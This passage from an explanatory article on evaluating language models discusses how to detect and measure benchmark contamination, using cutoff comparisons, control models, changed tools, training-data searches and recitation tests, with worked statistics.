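where d is the drop. For a drop of 5 points, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570. A drop of 10 points takes about 390 tasks on each side, and a drop of 20 points about 100.

Few tests of new tasks are this large. SGAnalog's circuit designs included 53 tasks from before Claude Fable 5's cutoff and 13 from after it. By this rule, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only drops of about 40 points or more, and the model's drop was smaller, at 31.5 points.

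The formula also requires the tasks to be independent, so running a model several times on the same task doesn't add to n. In *ORQA*, GPT-5.4 scored 77.8% on its three newest questions. No whole number of right answers out of three gives that percentage, so the figure probably averages repeated attempts. Repeats give a more precise measure of how well the model does on those three questions, but not on others. Tasks from the same software project aren't fully independent either. If they come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 1,570 tasks to about 4,400.

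Testing many models makes a false alarm more likely. If 12 models have no real drop in score and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems, compared 12 models on its original problems and on reworded versions. o1-mini's two scores differed by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. This difference is significant by itself, but not after correcting for the 12 comparisons.

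Even with enough tasks to rule out chance, tasks from before and after a cutoff may differ in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's success at predicting research topics before and after its cutoff and found a difference of 0.016, with an interval from −0.053 to 0.085. According to the paper, 0.085 is not an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the two periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. If the later topics were easier, that could hide a larger effect.

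### A control model with a later cutoff

A control model with a later training cutoff can show whether the newer tasks are harder. Suppose it and the suspect model both attempt every task in a set written before June 2026. The suspect's training data ends in June 2024 and the control's in June 2026, so the tasks written after June 2024 are new only to the suspect.

| | Tasks up to June 2024 | Later tasks | Drop |
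|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Control | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The control model's training data could have included tasks from both groups, so its 10-point drop suggests that the later tasks are harder. Subtracting that from the suspect model's 15-point drop leaves 5 points that may be due to the suspect model's exposure to the older tasks.

The subtraction makes the result noisier. If the four scores are independent, detecting a remaining 5-point difference takes about 3,100 tasks in each group. It usually takes fewer because two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

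Without a control, a drop in scores caused by harder questions can be mistaken for a sign of contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compared models' accuracy on original and reworded questions. On HellaSwag, a test where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, models that hadn't been trained on the test did about 21 points worse on the reworded version. Rewording had made the questions harder for every model, so without the uncontaminated models as controls, almost any model would have appeared contaminated.

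A control model with a later cutoff, however, has also been exposed to the tasks, so subtracting its drop in score works only if exposure helped it equally on the older and later tasks. The older tasks have had longer to spread across the web, so they may appear more often in the control's training data. The control would then score lower on the later tasks because it had memorized them less, and subtracting that drop would hide part of the same effect in the suspect model.

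A control model with a later training cutoff also has later knowledge. If the newer tasks use a new version of a library, the control may have learned that version, but the suspect model can't have. The suspect's score then falls on the newer tasks while the control's doesn't, just as it would if the older tasks had leaked. A control with a later cutoff can therefore help distinguish a leak from a change in difficulty, but it can't distinguish a leak from missing knowledge. A control with an earlier cutoff, like GPT-4-Turbo in LiveCodeBench, avoids both problems as long as all the tasks are new to it, though it may lack knowledge that even the older tasks need.

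Differences in ability between models can also distort the comparison. If the best image classifier had served as a control for the weakest, subtraction would have left 9.6 points of apparent inflation. Nearly all of that disappears on the Φ⁻¹ scale, but changing the scale doesn't help if exposure matters more on harder tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it judged contaminated from Multi-SWE-bench, a set of programming problems in several languages. The success rates of the ten best entries fell by about 20% on easy problems and 40% on medium ones. A weak model and a strong one could therefore gain different amounts from the same leak.

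A task that is hard for one model may be easier for another of equal ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared Llama models with equally able models from three other families, and between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier for one side. A control model from the suspect model's own family is therefore safer.

Having several models with overlapping abilities on each side of the cutoff also helps. When *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* grouped 69 models by whether they could have seen a benchmark, the unexposed ones were a handful of old, weak models. For GSM8k, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how the questions were weighted. The estimate became stable only with a benchmark released midway through the models' cutoffs, which put weak and strong models on both sides.

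The best control would thus be a model from the same family as the suspect model, with about the same ability and a later cutoff. But developers tend to release models this similar within months of each other, and 1,570 new tasks rarely appear in the few months between their cutoffs.

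## What can the two tests show together?

A researcher can test each model on old and new tasks, using both old and new tools for each. Both changes are needed because new tools alone don't reveal remembered answers, and new tasks alone don't reveal reliance on practised tool calls. The table shows which explanations of a gain each combination rules out and which it leaves open.

| | Old tools | New tools |
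|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Removes nothing. Leaves ability, remembered answers, practised tool calls and practice with this kind of task. | Removes practised tool calls. Leaves ability, remembered answers and practice with this kind of task. |
| New tasks | Removes remembered answers, if the cutoff dates are right. Leaves ability, practised tool calls and practice with this kind of task. | Removes remembered answers and practised tool calls. Leaves ability and practice with this kind of task. |

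The new tasks must postdate both models' cutoffs. The same tool change has to apply to old and new tasks, and it should barely affect control models' scores. The harness has to stay the same. On τ²-bench, Liu and colleagues ran old tasks with new tools, and Keren and colleagues ran new tasks with old tools. Their results are for different models, so they can't be combined into a table like this one.

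### An invented example

Suppose an earlier and a later model produce the following scores. All the numbers are invented.

| Tasks | Tools | Earlier model (%) | Later model (%) | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1.79 |
| Old | New | 36 | 66 | 30 | 1.24 |
| New | Old | 38 | 60 | 22 | 0.90 |
| New | New | 34 | 50 | 16 | 0.66 |

With both changes, the gain is 16 points instead of 40, so 40% of it survives. The two middle rows help to show what the other 24 points depended on. Let g be the part of the gain that needs neither the old tasks nor the old tools, a the part that needs the old tasks, b the part that needs the old tools, and c the part that needs both at once. Then

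g + a + b + c = 40

g + a = 30

g + b = 22

g = 16

so a is 14 points, b is 6 and c is 4. A memorised transcript of a solution would contribute to c, because the model can replay the exact calls only if neither the task nor the tool names have changed. Someone who ran the two tests separately and subtracted both losses (10 and 18 points) from 40 would count c twice and conclude that only 12 points survive.

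Points are a poor unit when scores are close to 0% or 100%, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, however much it improves. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such limit. In the example, the original gain in log-odds is

ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 1.79

and the gain with both changes is

ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.34/0.66) = 0.66

so about 37% survives, close to the 40% in points.

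The two scales can give very different results. Suppose the earlier model had scored 90% on the original test and 50% with both changes, and the later model 98% and 60%. The gain would grow from 8 to 10 points, but in log-odds it would shrink from 1.69 to 0.41, or 24% of its original size. The later model would have removed four fifths of the earlier model's failures on the original test but only a fifth on the new one, a difference that shows up in log-odds but not in points. The scales can also differ near 0%, where a rise from 1% to 5% is only 4 points but multiplies the odds of success by about five.

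Log-odds can also mislead when scores are close to 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, the odds roughly double when the number of correct answers rises from 98 to 99, so a single faulty task can change the result a lot. Reporting both scales is safer.

### What the surviving 16 points could be

The later model solved more new tasks with unfamiliar tools, which is good evidence that it can do something the earlier model can't. But it may have learned only this kind of task.

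*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training of this sort. NVIDIA built a practice environment to train the abilities measured by one benchmark, Vals.ai's Finance Agent, in which agents answer questions from company filings. The model used the same tools in training and evaluation, and NVIDIA compared its training questions with the benchmark's categories to find gaps to fill. A question about next year's filings would still be new to this model. If the model could also use a renamed search tool, much of its gain could survive both changes, and the four scores wouldn't show whether it had improved at other work, such as legal research.

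*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen 10,000 school maths problems of one type and can solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. The shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues produced is similar, since the gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks.

A related benchmark with a different kind of task is therefore a useful addition to the four combinations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar. How much such a comparison matters depends on the claim. The 16 points may be enough to show that a model has improved at customer-service requests, but not that it has improved at planning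 in general.

### Why the missing 24 points don't measure contamination

The part of the gain that depends on the old tools doesn't require a leak, because a developer can train on tasks it writes itself for a benchmark's public tools.

The part of the gain that depends on the old tasks doesn't require the model to have seen them either. Suppose the later model improved only at handling refunds, which make up half of the old tasks but a quarter of the new ones. Its gain would then be half as large on the new tasks.

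The effect of contamination could also be larger than 24 points. If both models had seen the old tasks, exposure might have inflated both scores, and subtracting one from the other would cancel some of the inflation. If the later model had trained on near-copies that also help with the new tasks, the remaining 16 points would include some inflation.

### Searching the training data

A developer can look for leaks directly by comparing its training data with the benchmark. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA searched its post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. A program shortlisted training samples that shared runs of 8 or 13 words with a question or had a similar embedding (a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning). Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each shortlisted sample would give a model an unfair advantage on the question.

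The search matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. NVIDIA removed the 20,671 matching samples before training, so 6.0% is not the share of questions that Nemotron saw. The true share could be higher or lower, because the search didn't cover the pretraining data. The matches were also spread unevenly across the benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accounted for 1,254 of them, and a quarter of the problems in the mathematics test MATH-500 had a match.

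NVIDIA also tested how much its method misses. It disguised questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and cutting off part of the text. The judge caught 87.5% of the disguised Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks and 79.1% of the disguised GPQA Diamond questions, with one false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. A search for shared wording alone caught about a quarter of the disguised questions. It would also have missed some of the real matches, such as MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese and changed to ask for the sum of the answer's numerator and denominator.

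Match rates from different developers are hard to compare. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, searched for shared runs of eight tokens and found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its data. NVIDIA removed about 0.09% of its samples. K2-Horizon's lower figure could mean cleaner data or a search that misses reworded questions. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that searches requiring matches longer than eight tokens missed contaminated questions. Searches can also flag clean data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports removing 17.41% of one multilingual dataset, mostly because of false matches.

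Even a correct match doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data dilutes the effect of a leak, and that fine-tuning on a benchmark's official training questions can overwrite test problems the model had memorised. Those experiments used one mathematics benchmark and very small models, so the size of these effects in a commercial model is unknown.

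### Getting a model to recite the test

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can check whether the model reproduces test questions that aren't in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, and 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0%.

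This is very strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how much the scores are inflated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each model's average with every reproduced question marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first place to last. On GSM8k, the school arithmetic test, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. Marking those questions wrong treats the model as unable to solve any problem it had memorised, which is far too harsh for a model of this quality.

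A model that recites none of a test may still have seen it, according to the paper. A model can also reproduce test text it hasn't seen. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and a model can write the second after reading the first.

Agents sometimes reveal exposure in their reasoning. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. This is weak evidence on its own, since vocal ranges are standard musical knowledge. A comparison with the model's predecessor is more convincing. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor in only one, according to an automatic judge.

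### Private test sets

Tasks kept private can be a better control than tasks written after a cutoff. If an organiser writes 1,000 tasks at the same time and publishes a random half, the two halves should be equally hard apart from chance. A higher score on the public half is then hard to explain unless the model was exposed to those tasks, whereas a drop at a cutoff might reflect a change in the tasks. Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark keep some tasks back.

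Keeping a test private doesn't prevent repeated use from inflating scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how a developer who keeps querying the same hidden test can gain information about it without seeing its questions. Suppose 50 versions of a model all have a true success rate of 50% on a private test of 400 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, and a developer who keeps that version will report a gain that a fresh test wouldn't reproduce.

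Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to its provider. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists training on user data among the sources of contamination that developers can't fully eliminate. An organiser can ask the provider not to store the questions but usually has to trust that it complies.

Outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults. Independent reviewers could find the broken tests in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because anyone can read those tasks.

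### Changing the old tasks

Rewording an old task leaves its answer or method the same, so a model that remembers those can still use them.

MaxxBench goes further by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and updating the tests to match. For instance, an agent may have to use lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

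The paper suggests that these drops may mean the models overfitted to the original tasks. The drops could also have occurred because the modified tasks are harder, and the comparison has no control model to show by how much. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank only from 8.0 points to 5.5, a change well within the noise for 89 tasks. So the results provide little evidence about whether Kimi's advantage on the original tasks came from exposure.

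### What a report should state

Anyone who wants to judge a benchmark gain needs enough detail to rule out the alternatives. A report on new tasks or new tools should give:

- each model's stated training cutoff, where the date comes from, and whether it covers post-training;
- the date on which each task's content first became public, and how the researchers determined it;
- how people or programs wrote the new tasks, what they carried over from the old ones, and how they chose which to keep;
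- the complete old and new tool schemas, with the harness and its settings;
- the control models, and the reasons for thinking that they lack the suspected exposure;
- every model's score for each combination of tasks and tools, with the number of tasks and a confidence interval.

The harness belongs on the list even when nobody has deliberately changed the tools. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 Super in six harnesses, and it scored highest on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex.

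Benchmark papers omit intervals more often than any other item. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the invented example, 40% of the gain remains. With 400 old and 400 new tasks, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 22% to 58% if all the scores are independent. The 4 points for c would have a standard error of nearly 7, so they could easily be due to chance.

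A report that includes a search for leaks should also show how well the search works and whether the matches affect the result. For *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), researchers tested their search by planting 28 passages from the training data in benchmark questions, and it found all of them. They then recalculated the model's gain on ChartMuseum, a test of reading charts. The gain was 6.51 points without the one question the search had flagged, and 6.46 without the two whose charts overlapped with training charts. Both intervals run from about 4.9 to 8.1 points, so the overlap they found can't explain the gain.
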